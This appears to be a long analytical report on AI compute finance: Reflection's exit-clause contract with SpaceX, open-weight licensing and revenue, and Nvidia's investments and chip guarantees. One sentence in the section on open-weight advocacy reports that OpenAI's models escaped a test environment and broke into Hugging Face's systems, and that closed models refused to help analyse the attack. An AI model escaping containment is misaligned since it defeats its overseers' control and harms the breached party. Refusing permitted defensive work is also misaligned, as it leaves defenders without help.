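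It is harder to tell what Thinking Machines Lab's reported contract with Google Cloud commits each side to, because a description such as "multibillion-dollar" doesn't show how much of the money is firmly committed. For example, $2 billion over three years would rent about 7,000 chips at $11 an hour each. Google has also been short of computing power. A Google Cloud spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the company was renting from SpaceX as "bridge capacity" because demand for its AI agent platform had exceeded expectations (CGTN, 2026). So Thinking Machines relies on a supplier that builds competing models and has itself had to rent chips from another competitor.

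### Borrowing against a signed contract

A cloud company often borrows most of the money to buy its chips. The chips are poor security for a loan on their own because they lose value quickly. A signed contract is better security because the lender can see from it how much rent to expect.

In a typical arrangement, the cloud company sets up a separate company to own the chips and hold the customer's contract. A lender advances this new company most of the chips' purchase price. The customer's rent goes into a restricted account, which covers running costs and loan repayments before the cloud company can take any profit. If the customer stops paying, the lender can seize the chips and try to rent or sell them.

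Suppose a cluster costs $600 million. The cloud company puts in $120 million and borrows $480 million at 8 per cent, which it must repay over three years in equal monthly instalments of about $15 million. If the tenant has signed a firm three-year contract, its rent can cover every instalment. If the tenant can leave after six months, the cloud company could still owe $408 million when it does, with no guarantee of a new tenant, so most lenders would refuse the loan or lend much less.

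The lender also looks at the tenant's credit, because even a firm contract depends on the tenant's ability to pay. Nebius has a five-year contract worth up to $27 billion with Meta and another worth up to $19.4 billion with Microsoft, and a lender can be fairly confident that both will pay. Reflection is a riskier tenant. It had raised close to $2.6 billion by mid-July, according to The Next Web, and was in talks to raise another $2.5 billion. The money it had already raised would have covered only 17 of its 42 payments to SpaceX, even if it had spent nothing on anything else. A tenant in that position may have to pay a higher price, prepay more or find a guarantor, a role that Nvidia has taken on for some cloud companies.

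SpaceX's own borrowing shows how weak credit raises the cost of debt. When it absorbed the AI company xAI, SpaceX took on debts that included a secured note at 12.5 per cent, and refinanced them with a short-term loan. In June it sold $25 billion of bonds at an average of 5.855 per cent and used the proceeds to pay off that loan, according to The Primer Desk (2026), a website that analyses company accounts. On the $480 million loan above, the higher rate would add about $54 million in interest over three years. Some of the gap between the two rates reflects changes in the market and different repayment dates, but lenders also charge less when they trust the borrower.

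Those bonds are also why SpaceX can accept tenants who are free to leave. Its lenders rely on the whole company for repayment, including its profitable Starlink satellite internet business and the $85.7 billion it raised in its share sale, so they do not need Reflection to stay until 2029. The Primer Desk regards the tenants' freedom to leave as a weakness in the AI business, because SpaceX cannot cancel the capital commitments it made to serve them. In the second quarter alone, SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on equipment and buildings for AI, more than all its contracted sales, though it uses some of that capacity itself. A neocloud that finances each cluster separately would find it much harder to offer such short notice.

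### Renting from a company that builds models

SpaceX trains its own Grok models at Colossus 2, where Reflection rents capacity. It has told investors that its contracts permit "reallocation of that capacity for our own internal initiatives if needed". SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in a May post quoted by capefearadvisors that the Anthropic deal's short term "was our request, not Anthropic's" and that SpaceX "might need it back" if computing power became very scarce.

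A compute provider that also builds models has an extra reason to end a contract. Nebius would gain from dropping a customer only if another offered more. SpaceX could also gain by using the chips for Grok, or even by slowing down a competitor, although there is no sign that it has tried to do so with Reflection. SpaceX would also lose little revenue by ending Reflection's contract. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports AI revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter, and Reflection's full fee of $450 million a quarter is about 6 per cent of that. Anthropic's full fee would be about half of that revenue, which gives Anthropic far more influence over SpaceX.

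Even if the supplier never looks at a tenant's data, it can probably also see how many chips are busy and when a long run starts or ends. Under Anthropic's contracts, the customer keeps the rights to its models and data, and Reflection would want the same. An open-weight developer has less to protect in one respect, because it plans to publish its weights anyway, but its unreleased models, training data and methods could still be valuable to a rival.

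A compute deal can include an option for the supplier to buy its tenant. In April 2026, Cursor agreed to use SpaceX's chips and help improve Grok, and gave SpaceX an option to buy the company. If SpaceX had abandoned the option, it would have owed Cursor $10 billion, $8.5 billion of it under the compute agreement. Within months, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

SpaceX has reasons to keep Reflection as a customer. It wants to sign more customers, and dropping one would alarm the others. It also told investors in its prospectus that it had enough capacity for its own models and its obligations to Anthropic. But it signed the Google and Reflection contracts after that, and a forecast of spare capacity protects Reflection less than a longer notice period would.

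### Planning research on 90 days' notice

Ninety days' notice is enough to finish some training runs. If Reflection had received notice on the day it began pretraining Beam, it would have had just enough time for the two months of pretraining and four weeks of reinforcement learning, provided nothing went wrong. Ninety days would not have been enough for the months of experiments that come before such a run, or for training a much larger model on the same chips.

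The greater difficulty is finding a replacement. SpaceX is most likely to want its chips back when they are scarce, which is when Reflection would struggle to rent 18,000 more. During the shortage of spring 2026, a developer that lost its cluster could have waited longer than its notice period for a new one, while still paying its researchers. Moving would also take time, because the team would have to copy its data and adapt its software to a different network.

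When chips are plentiful, the short notice helps the tenant. If Reflection signed at $15.50 per chip per hour, its $150 million a month rents about 13,300 chips. The same chips would cost about $107 million a month at SpaceX's newer price of $11, so Reflection could threaten to leave unless SpaceX gave it that price. SpaceX has the same bargaining power when rents rise. The agreed price therefore protects either company for about three months, even though the contract runs for three and a half years.

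For a startup, this may be a reasonable exchange. A firm promise to pay $6.3 billion would have been more than twice what Reflection had raised, and one failed funding round could then have bankrupted it. The exit clause lets it cut back to what it can afford within a quarter. The clause may well be why such a young company could rent so many chips.

A developer can reduce the danger by saving its progress often, keeping its software portable and renting from more than one supplier. Reflection has a second supplier, Nebius, but it is much smaller. The reinforcement learning run that took Beam four weeks would take about 14 weeks on 3,000 chips from Nebius.

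## How can a developer pay for compute when it gives the weights away?

An open-weight developer pays to train a model, and then any company with enough chips can sell access to it. Suppose a developer spends $150 million on training and expects to sell 100 trillion tokens before the model goes out of date. To recover the training cost, it has to add $1.50 to the price of every million tokens. A host that downloaded the weights didn't pay for training, so it can charge $1.50 less and make the same profit. If several hosts compete, the price should fall towards the cost of running the model.

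Meta's Muse Spark Open had this kind of competition from its first day. Marshall reports that four hosts on OpenRouter listed it at the same price of $1.25 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $4.25 per million output tokens, which it writes.

A developer can delay competition by selling access before it publishes the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only on its own platform from 16 July 2026 and released the weights 11 days later. Eleven days is little time to recover the cost of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, so developers need other sources of income.

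### Selling access to its own model

Some customers prefer to buy from a model's developer even after the weights are public. Moonshot sells access to its models through its own apps and API. Its annual recurring revenue, or what it would earn in a year if current subscriptions and usage continued, reached $300 million in June 2026, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Moonshot reached that level before it launched K3, with models whose weights were mostly public.

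But a hosted service needs its own chips, which may be the same ones the developer wants for training. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups, according to the technology blog Interconnected (not Interconnects). When a developer runs out of capacity, other hosts serve the remaining customers and keep the revenue. They also serve customers who would never send sensitive data to a Chinese company.

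Reflection has not yet earned anything from its own hosted version of Beam. The service was free during its public beta in October, and the company was still deciding what to charge. Partners such as Baseten could already set their own prices.

### Support, customisation and government contracts

A developer can also sell things that don't come with the download, such as its engineers' time or a version of the model trained on a customer's private data. The French company Mistral has built much of its business this way. It installs models on customers' machines and sells a product called Forge for building custom models, according to 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026). Moonshot has a similar side business, in which its engineers help companies such as AsiaInfo Technologies and Kingsoft Cloud deploy its models, according to the research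 firm Sacra.

Competitors can't earn this income just by downloading the weights, although a consultancy could learn to install and adapt the same model. But the work is labor-intensive. Reflection has about 230 employees, so each would have to bring in nearly $8 million a year to cover the $1.8 billion it pays SpaceX in rent.

Governments are attractive customers because their contracts can be large and because many of them want "sovereign AI", which usually means AI that a country can run and control without depending on a foreign company. Open weights suit this aim because a government that holds them can keep running the model even if the developer fails or the developer's home country cuts off access. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI* argues that Mistral fell behind its American and Chinese rivals for lack of computing power and funding, and then repositioned itself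 around European sovereignty. In that account, the shortage of compute helped push it towards customers who value control as well as capability.

Reflection is pursuing the same market. It has an agreement with the US Department of Energy covering 17 national laboratories, another with the Pentagon for classified networks, and plans for a 250-megawatt "sovereign AI factory" in South Korea with the retail group Shinsegae. The forecasting company FutureSearch describes all of these as memoranda with no price attached. It thinks such deals could suddenly add $100 million in revenue or come to nothing. That $100 million would pay for 20 days of the SpaceX contract.

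### Keeping a better model closed

Some developers publish one model and charge for a stronger one. Meta released Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud. The open model attracts other developers, some of whom may later pay for the closed one.

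Selling a closed model alongside an open one works only if the closed model is noticeably better. Each improvement to the open model gives customers less reason to pay for the closed one, so a developer that relies on closed sales has a motive to hold back its open releases.

A developer may also stop publishing weights for a while. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Meta's Llama models, first released in February 2023, gave the company influence over other developers while rivals earned more by selling access. When Meta launched the first Muse Spark in April 2026, it kept the weights private and offered the API only to selected partners, which Fortune (2026) called "even more proprietary" than its rivals' paid models. Meta said at the time that it hoped to open later versions, and it did so in October.

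Meta can change its policy on open weights because it doesn't depend on model sales. *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta, like Google, can use advertising revenue to subsidise both training and inference, while other laboratories have to rely on subscriptions and API margins. Meta's advertising business could also outlast any particular policy on open weights.

### Licences that charge the hosts

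A developer can recover some of the training cost by publishing the weights under a licence that requires companies hosting the model to pay. It claims copyright in the weights and can therefore set conditions on their commercial use. These conditions differ widely between Beam, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Kimi K3 License | Muse Model License |
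| Large company using it internally | Free | Free, unless the company also sells model access | No revenue rule reported |
| Large company selling access | Free | Separate agreement above $20 million in revenue | Separate agreement above $20 million in revenue |
| Display of the model's name | Not required | Required for the largest products | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the work without paying royalties, provided they pass on the licence and keep its notices. The grant is irrevocable, so Reflection can choose stricter terms for its next model but cannot start charging for copies of Beam already in circulation. Reflection earns nothing when other companies sell Beam unless they choose to pay it for something else, such as technical help.

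Moonshot used to be nearly as generous. Its licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, added one condition to the permissive MIT License: a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. The K3 licence is much stricter about hosting. If a company runs a "Model as a Service" business and, together with its affiliates, has more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before any commercial use (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

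The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to Kimi, so Amazon would need an agreement before selling any K3 tokens. The clause also covers derivative works, so a host cannot avoid it by training the model a little further and selling the result under another name. According to Sacra, the definition of a model service excludes companies that sell end-user products with a model built in. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

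The clause requires the host to negotiate but doesn't set a price. In August 2026, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*. The talks were at an early stage, and the parties had not yet agreed on how to divide the revenue, who could see the data or how to audit the number of tokens sold. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies.

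At K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30 per cent royalty would give Moonshot $4.50. Moonshot would earn at least as much by selling those tokens itself only if it could serve them for $10.50 or less. Under a royalty, the host supplies all the chips, so a developer that is short of compute could find a royalty worth more than a hosted service of its own.

K3's prices may already reflect such agreements. Most of its first seven hosts on OpenRouter charged the same as Moonshot. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* calls this odd, since hosts with different chips and software should have different costs, but it found no evidence that Moonshot sets a common price. A price comparison with Muse Spark Open is inconclusive. Per active parameter, K3's output tokens cost about 40 per cent more, which would leave room for a royalty, but its input tokens cost slightly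 less.

Competition limits how much a developer can earn from a licence. DeepSeek publishes V4.1-Flash under the MIT License, so a host that finds Moonshot's terms too expensive can offer that model instead and pay no licence fee. Moonshot can charge only for K3's advantage over the best model with a free licence, and that advantage may not last long.

A signed agreement could also make it easier for the US government to cut off Moonshot's income from American hosts. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that US courts might treat a plain download of weights as an exempt transfer of information. A contract with Moonshot is more clearly a business transaction, which the government could block or forbid through sanctions.

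Meta uses the same $20 million figure as Moonshot, but what it charges hosts under its separate agreements is unconfirmed. Meta's older *Llama 3.2 Community License* required a company to request a licence only if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. That condition affected a few of the world's largest consumer technology companies and almost no hosts.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, has gone further than either company. Its licence for M2.7 keeps the model free for personal, academic and non-profit use but not for general commercial use, according to the programming site BestHub. The site links the change to cheap coding subscriptions that Chinese cloud companies had built on open models.

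### How many tokens would pay Reflection's rent?

Reflection's rent at SpaceX comes to $1.8 billion a year. Since Beam had no price of its own at launch, the launch price of Muse Spark Open can stand in for it:

$1.8 billion ÷ $4.25 per million tokens ≈ 424 trillion output tokens a year

That is about 1.2 trillion tokens a day, about 21 times the daily average for the preview version of Arcee's Trinity Large in its first two months on OpenRouter, even counting input tokens.

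The estimate leaves out income from input tokens. If customers sent three input tokens for every output token, each million output tokens would bring in $8, including the income from input, and Reflection would need to sell 225 trillion output tokens. Programming agents often use far more input than output, which would lower that number further, although hosts commonly discount input that the model has already processed.

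Two other factors make the target harder to reach. Beam uses 23 billion active parameters per token and Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion, so hosts can probably run Beam more cheaply. If the price fell in proportion, to about $2.33, Reflection would need to sell about 770 trillion output tokens. Reflection also advertises Beam as finishing tasks in fewer tokens, which is good for customers but means Reflection earns less for the same work unless it can charge more per token.

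Serving the model also costs money. If this took 60 per cent of the $4.25 price, an assumed share, only $1.70 per million tokens would be left for the rent, and the target would rise to more than 1,000 trillion output tokens. Reflection could avoid some of this cost by serving customers on the chips it already rents from SpaceX. To produce 424 trillion tokens a year, about 18,000 chips would each have to generate roughly 750 tokens a second without a break. The calculations would use less than 2 per cent of a B300's peak BF16 speed, so the chips could probably manage it even with memory delays. But they would have little time left to train the next model, and Reflection would still have to find the customers.

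The table compares the rent with what open-weight developers earn or might earn. The token column converts each amount to tokens at $4.25 per million, ignoring input tokens and serving costs.

| Developer | Annualised revenue | Basis | Equivalent output tokens | Share of $1.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $300 million | Reported for June 2026 | 71 trillion | 17% |
| Mistral | About $312 million | FutureSearch's comparison figure, two and a half years in | 73 trillion | 17% |
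| Reflection, median | $60 million | **Forecast** for the end of 2027 | 14 trillion | 3% |
| Reflection, top of range | $380 million | **Forecast** for the end of 2027 | 89 trillion | 21% |

FutureSearch made both Reflection forecasts, and the low end of its revenue range is only $5 million. The range is wide because revenue depends heavily on whether the government agreements become paid contracts. Even at the high end, a year's revenue would cover only about 11 weeks of compute rent. Mistral may well earn more now than the table shows, since its figure is from an earlier stage of its growth.

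The cost of a single training run would be much easier to recover. Beam's reinforcement learning would have cost up to $77 million at the November price of a B300, and selling 18 trillion output tokens at $4.25 per million would bring in about that much. But a developer that stops after one run will soon have an outdated model. FutureSearch notes that the top open-weight model has changed every month or two, and it ranked Beam tenth at its release. The rent pays for the experiments and successors that a company needs to keep competing, so sales of each model have to cover much more than its own training.

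### Investors cover the difference

For now, investors pay most of Reflection's compute bill. FutureSearch estimates that Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion in total, including a round of roughly $2.5 billion in March 2026. That round is apparently the same money that The Next Web described in July as still under negotiation. If Reflection had the full $4.6 billion when the SpaceX contract began and spent it only on SpaceX and Nebius, the money would last about 26 months, until late summer 2028, but both contracts run into 2029. Reflection could use its exit clause with SpaceX to cut back before the money ran out, but it would need more revenue or another round to keep its present cluster for the full term.

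Moonshot also depends on investors, even though it earns far more. It raised over $2 billion in May 2026 and then prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong, where it hoped to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). A funding round under way at the time valued it at $50 billion, about 167 times its annualised revenue in June. Investors at that price are paying for expected growth, little of which has happened yet. By September, Moonshot was considering a second listing in Shanghai. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes this partly to its need for cash and partly to a queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong.

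Mistral announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Some investors in the round may want more than a financial return. A cloud company that owns part of a model developer, as Alibaba does with Moonshot, could also gain from having more models to host.

### Are open weights a viable business?

The best argument that a developer can give its weights away and still pay for compute comes from Moonshot's history. Its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Developers outside China then found the open models cheap and useful for programming, and by July 2026 K3 was on the front page of the *New York Times*. On this view, not every token sold by another host is lost income, because many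 of those customers would never have heard of a closed Kimi. Most customers also can't easily run K3 themselves because it needs so much hardware. They will probably buy access from a provider, and the new licence lets Moonshot collect a share.

Sceptics can point to the same licence as evidence that unrestricted weights don't pay for themselves. Moonshot introduced it because letting other companies host its model for free left them with too much of the revenue, and the licence now restricts the businesses most able to distribute the model. Meta has also tightened its terms for hosts, and both Meta and Alibaba have kept stronger models closed. The developers that can afford to give everything away may be those with patient investors or another product to sell, such as Meta's advertising, Alibaba's cloud services or Nvidia's chips.

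Moonshot and Mistral show that an open-weight developer can earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but neither revenue figure shows that customers cover the full cost of training. Developers' costs vary widely. At its June revenue rate, Moonshot would take about 24 days to earn the $20 million that Arcee's entire project cost, but six months to earn one month of Reflection's rent.

Reflection has one of the largest compute bills of any open-weight startup, and its licence brings in no royalties. That makes sense if Beam wins government and enterprise contracts quickly, but FutureSearch forecasts that Reflection will still need outside money at the end of 2027. One possible source is Nvidia, which already owns part of the company. According to FutureSearch, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it outright.

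## Why does Nvidia finance open-weight developers, and what control does it gain?

Nvidia can gain from an open-weight model even if it earns nothing from the model directly, because most people who train or run one use Nvidia's chips. It also has far more money than the developers it supports. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the three months to October 2026, and less than three hours of that revenue would have covered Reflection's monthly rent at SpaceX.

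### Why a chip maker wants cheap models

Suppose a company has $1 million a month to spend on AI. A closed model costs $10 per million tokens, of which $4 pays for computing and the rest goes to the developer. An open model needs the same computing but costs $5, because several hosts compete to sell it. The company can buy 100 billion tokens from the closed developer or 200 billion from a host. If it chooses the host, it pays for $800,000 of computing instead of $400,000.

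This works only if customers use more tokens when the price falls. If the company needed only 100 billion tokens, it would save $500,000 and demand for chips would stay the same. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects demand to keep growing because AI agents work through many steps on their own. He estimated on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using a model directly. Huang has an interest in that forecast, but the chip shortage in 2026 suggests that demand has so far stayed high.

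Open models also attract customers who are unlikely to design their own chips. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic are designing theirs, as an analyst pointed out on the same call. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew 13 per cent, while sales to its other data centre customers grew 25 per cent, to $40 billion of the $89 billion total. These other customers include neoclouds, businesses and governments. A government agency that wants to run AI on its own machines needs a model it can download. Otherwise it would have to buy access from a closed developer, which might not use Nvidia's chips.

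But cheap open models could hurt some of Nvidia's largest customers. Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in frontier AI companies, and it expects the ones it supports financially to provide about a quarter of its business next year. If open models force closed developers to cut their prices, those investments could lose value. When an analyst raised this conflict, Huang replied that the world needs both kinds, that Nvidia's chips run both, and that he is "very happy" as long as models succeed.

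### The public case for open weights

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they mostly sell closed models. Anthropic did not sign.

Nvidia then launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose founding members include Thinking Machines. It argued that people defending computer systems need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. That month, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used open ones, which gave the argument some support. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because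 the developer cannot recall or update the weights after releasing them.

Huang also makes an economic case. He told investors that companies should rent the best AI they can get, but that every large company, startup and country also needs to build specialised AI from its own knowledge. Open models give them a starting point. Axios observes that a company's position on open weights often matches how it makes money, and Nvidia's does. Nvidia would therefore probably support open models even without the security argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

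Competition from China may be another motive, though Chinese models don't necessarily reduce Nvidia's sales. An American host that serves Kimi on Nvidia's hardware is as useful to Nvidia as one that serves Beam. On the August call, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, named eight leading families of open models that run on its chips, and five were Chinese.

This could change if Chinese developers design their models mainly for Huawei's chips, or if the US government restricts Chinese models, which it was debating in July. A strong American alternative would protect Nvidia's sales in either case. It could also earn Nvidia some goodwill from the US government, whose permission it needs to sell advanced chips in China. *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the Trump administration hopes Reflection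 will rival cheap Chinese models.

### Buying shares in developers

Nvidia led Reflection's $2 billion funding round in October 2025 and has invested a total of $800 million in the company, according to *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more* (Riley, 2026). That is about 17 per cent of the $4.6 billion that FutureSearch estimates Reflection has raised. The $800 million would cover a little over five months of rent at SpaceX, but it is less than 2 per cent of what Nvidia says it has invested in frontier AI companies.

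The investment alone probably gives Nvidia little formal control. Reflection's latest round valued it at $25 billion before the new money, so $800 million could have bought only a minority of the shares, even at the lower prices of earlier rounds. Nvidia has more influence because Reflection may need its money again. Reflection's revenue is far below its rent for computing power, and both of its known cloud contracts are for Nvidia chips. Switching to another make of chip could upset Nvidia, which is both its main supplier and one of its largest investors.

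Nvidia has much less influence over a model once it is public. Anyone can adapt Beam to run on other chips, and Reflection cannot withdraw the Apache licence on the published weights, so Nvidia cannot stop people from using the model. It can still affect whether Reflection is able to train the next one.

### Nemotron and the reported $26 billion

Nvidia also develops its own open-weight models. The Nemotron 3 family has versions with 30 billion, roughly 100 billion and around 500 billion parameters, according to *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models*. In August 2026, Nvidia was working on a much larger model that could exceed a trillion parameters. In March, Nvidia had set up the Nemotron Coalition with Mistral, Thinking Machines, the search company Perplexity and others to combine computing resources and expertise.

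Developing its own model, Nemotron, lets Nvidia design software and hardware together and give customers a reason to choose its chips. In August, Amazon agreed to offer Nemotron through its cloud services and install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs as part of an expanded partnership. If Nemotron helps sell even a small fraction of an order that size, Nvidia doesn't need to charge for the model.

Nvidia can build a training cluster more cheaply than its customers can. Its gross margin was 75 per cent in the quarter to July, so hardware it sells for $100 million costs it about $25 million to supply. The saving is smaller while chips are scarce, because Nvidia gives up a sale for each chip it keeps. It also rents computing power from cloud companies, many of which bought the chips from Nvidia.

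Those rental agreements are the source of the claim that Nvidia is spending $26 billion on open models. In its results for the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia reported $26.0 billion of multi-year cloud service agreements, up from $12.6 billion three months earlier, which it said support its "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is Nvidia's computing service, which it runs with other cloud companies. The payments run into fiscal 2031 and beyond, and peak at $6 billion a year in fiscal 2027 and 2028. Nvidia's fiscal 2027 ends in January 2027.

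By July 2026, the agreements had grown to $29 billion. Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27* quotes Kress as saying that Nvidia's cloud agreements and data centre leases support research ranging from chip design and testing to open models and self-driving software. The open models include Nemotron, as well as Cosmos and GR00T, which are for robotics and other physical uses.

The $26 billion therefore doesn't measure Nvidia's spending on open models, because some of it pays for other research and Nvidia may also train models on machines that these agreements don't cover. Still, the open-model share could be large by a startup's standards. If open models received a third of the $6 billion due in one peak year, that would be $2 billion, more than Reflection's annual rent at SpaceX.

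### How the AI Compute Partnership works

Lenders prefer a neocloud with one creditworthy, long-term tenant, but startups want smaller amounts of capacity for shorter periods. Nvidia introduced the AI Compute Partnership on 1 July 2026 to help neoclouds borrow without such a tenant. It works roughly as follows:

1. The neocloud plans a data centre with Nvidia chips and expects to rent it to many customers.
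2. Nvidia makes a take-or-pay commitment on part of the capacity, which guarantees the neocloud a minimum revenue.
3. An outside lender uses that guarantee as security and lends the neocloud money for the chips.
4. The neocloud buys the chips from Nvidia and rents them to customers.
5. If it cannot rent out enough of them, Nvidia pays for the unsold capacity. If revenue exceeds an agreed level, Nvidia takes a share of the excess, reportedly 50 per cent.

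*Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the neoclouds as getting chips without paying the full cost upfront. But Nvidia doesn't have to wait for its money, because the lender pays most of the price. Kress told investors that Nvidia is "not making loans" and that it gets paid twice, first for the hardware and then from the rent.

The $600 million cluster in the earlier loan example shows how the guarantee might work. The neocloud owed its lender about $15 million a month. If running costs were another $5 million, Nvidia might guarantee revenue of $20 million a month. If customers paid $26 million one month, Nvidia would receive half of the $6 million excess. If they paid only $12 million, Nvidia would pay the missing $8 million in return for the use of the idle chips.

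Nvidia can afford this risk better than a bank could because it has already profited from the sale. If Nvidia received $400 million of the cluster's cost, its gross profit at a 75 per cent margin would be $300 million. That would cover a monthly shortfall of $8 million for just over three years, slightly longer than the loan lasts.

The first two partners were Sharon AI and Firmus. Sharon AI, an Australian cloud company, planned to install up to 40,000 GB300s, and Firmus planned a campus in Indonesia with up to 170,000 GPUs. In its announcement, Nvidia gave Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI as examples of companies that need this kind of capacity. All three host open-weight models, so the programme could help such models reach users as well as help developers train them.

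Nvidia had made $36 billion of commitments under the programme by late August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. The commitments typically last six years. If that sum covered all 210,000 chips in the first two deals for six years, it would guarantee about $3.26 per GPU-hour, less than a third of the B300's rental price in November. The actual guaranteed rate could be higher, because Nvidia guarantees only part of each site, or lower, if the total includes other partners. At a rate near $3.26, Nvidia would lose money only if rents collapsed or many of the chips had no tenant.

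### Who may rent the chips

On 27 August, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia had paused some of these deals. According to Sophia's summary of the report for Reuters, Nvidia had told some cloud companies that they could rent the chips only to customers it approved. It also preferred them to serve several smaller AI companies instead of one large one. Some potential partners disliked how much control this gave Nvidia, and Nvidia employees worried that the programme could attract antitrust scrutiny.

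Approving a neocloud's customers is hard to reconcile with Kress's description of Nvidia the day before as "a neutral partner to every sovereign and neocloud". A guarantor has ordinary reasons to check tenants, since it pays if they don't, and several small tenants are less likely to all leave at once than one large tenant is to leave. But Nvidia also benefits if no single customer becomes big enough to demand lower prices or develop its own chips.

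The preference could help small open-weight developers like Arcee by reserving some capacity that a large closed developer might otherwise book years ahead. It would also make them dependent on Nvidia's approval. A developer that had begun training on a competitor's chips might find it harder to rent from a neocloud that Nvidia guarantees, although the reports of the dispute don't describe Nvidia refusing anyone for that reason.

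Nvidia told reporters that its new model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware calls this a denial, but notes that the *Journal* had reported a halt to only some deals. Both accounts could therefore be true. Neither Sharon AI nor Firmus had said whether the pause affected its deal, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026). If the pause is real, it mostly hurts cloud companies that can't borrow without a guarantee, since hyperscalers can buy chips with their own money.

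Nvidia would have considerable power even without this programme because it cannot fill all its orders. In August it expected demand to double in the next fiscal year but its sales to grow only about 70 per cent, which would leave about 15 per cent of demand unmet. Nvidia has to decide which customers wait, and a neocloud that gets its chips late cannot rent them to a developer on time.

### How Poolside lost its cluster

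Poolside is an American startup that makes AI models for writing software. Eiso Kant, a software developer, and Jason Warner, a former chief technology officer of GitHub, founded it in 2023. It openly releases the weights of some of its models, including Laguna S.

In late 2025, Poolside had the chance to secure a cluster of 40,000 GB300s that would be ready in January. That is more than twice the roughly 18,000 chips that Reflection probably rents from SpaceX. Poolside needed to raise $2 billion within six weeks, but it failed and lost the cluster. The company concluded that without more chips and capital it would soon struggle to compete at the frontier.

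At $5 per GPU-hour, a cluster of that size costs about $146 million a month. Even if Poolside had raised the $2 billion, the money would have lasted only about 14 months at that rate, or about six months at the $11 per GPU-hour that SpaceX charged in late 2026. Investors had to judge whether Poolside could earn or raise enough to continue after that.

*Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license Model Factory, the software Poolside uses to build its models. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 of Poolside's employees and invested $1 billion in the remaining company, which it valued at $12 billion before the investment. On those terms, the $1 billion would buy about 7.7 per cent of the shares. The new employees will work on Nemotron.

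Poolside's three founders are staying, and the company can license Model Factory to others. It told investors in a letter that the deal is "not an acquisition and it is not an acquihire" (buying a company mainly for its staff). But Nvidia gets much of what it would want from an acquisition, including the technology and a large group of experienced engineers.

The $7 billion is three and a half times what Poolside had needed for the cluster, but Poolside plans to distribute $6 billion of it to its investors by the end of 2027. The $1 billion it keeps is half of what it tried to raise in 2025, and it also has to rebuild its team. Its investors have done well from the deal, but Poolside may now find it harder to train a frontier model.

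It is unclear whether losing the cluster ended Poolside's chances. The timing fits, but investors may have refused the $2 billion because they already doubted the company. The case shows that a developer can fail to get compute for lack of money even when the chips are available. It also shows how a supplier can benefit from a customer's shortage. Nvidia has the chips that Poolside couldn't afford and will now train its own models on them, using Poolside's software and former staff.

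### The talks with Reflection

In October 2026, five days after Reflection released Beam, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia was in talks to buy the company or invest more in it. The talks were at an early stage, according to Reuters' *Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it* (2026). Riley and Constantin write that Nvidia could buy Reflection, increase its stake, supply it with more chips, or hire its staff and license its technology as it did with Poolside. Bloomberg separately reported that the companies were discussing investment or computing power but had not agreed on terms.

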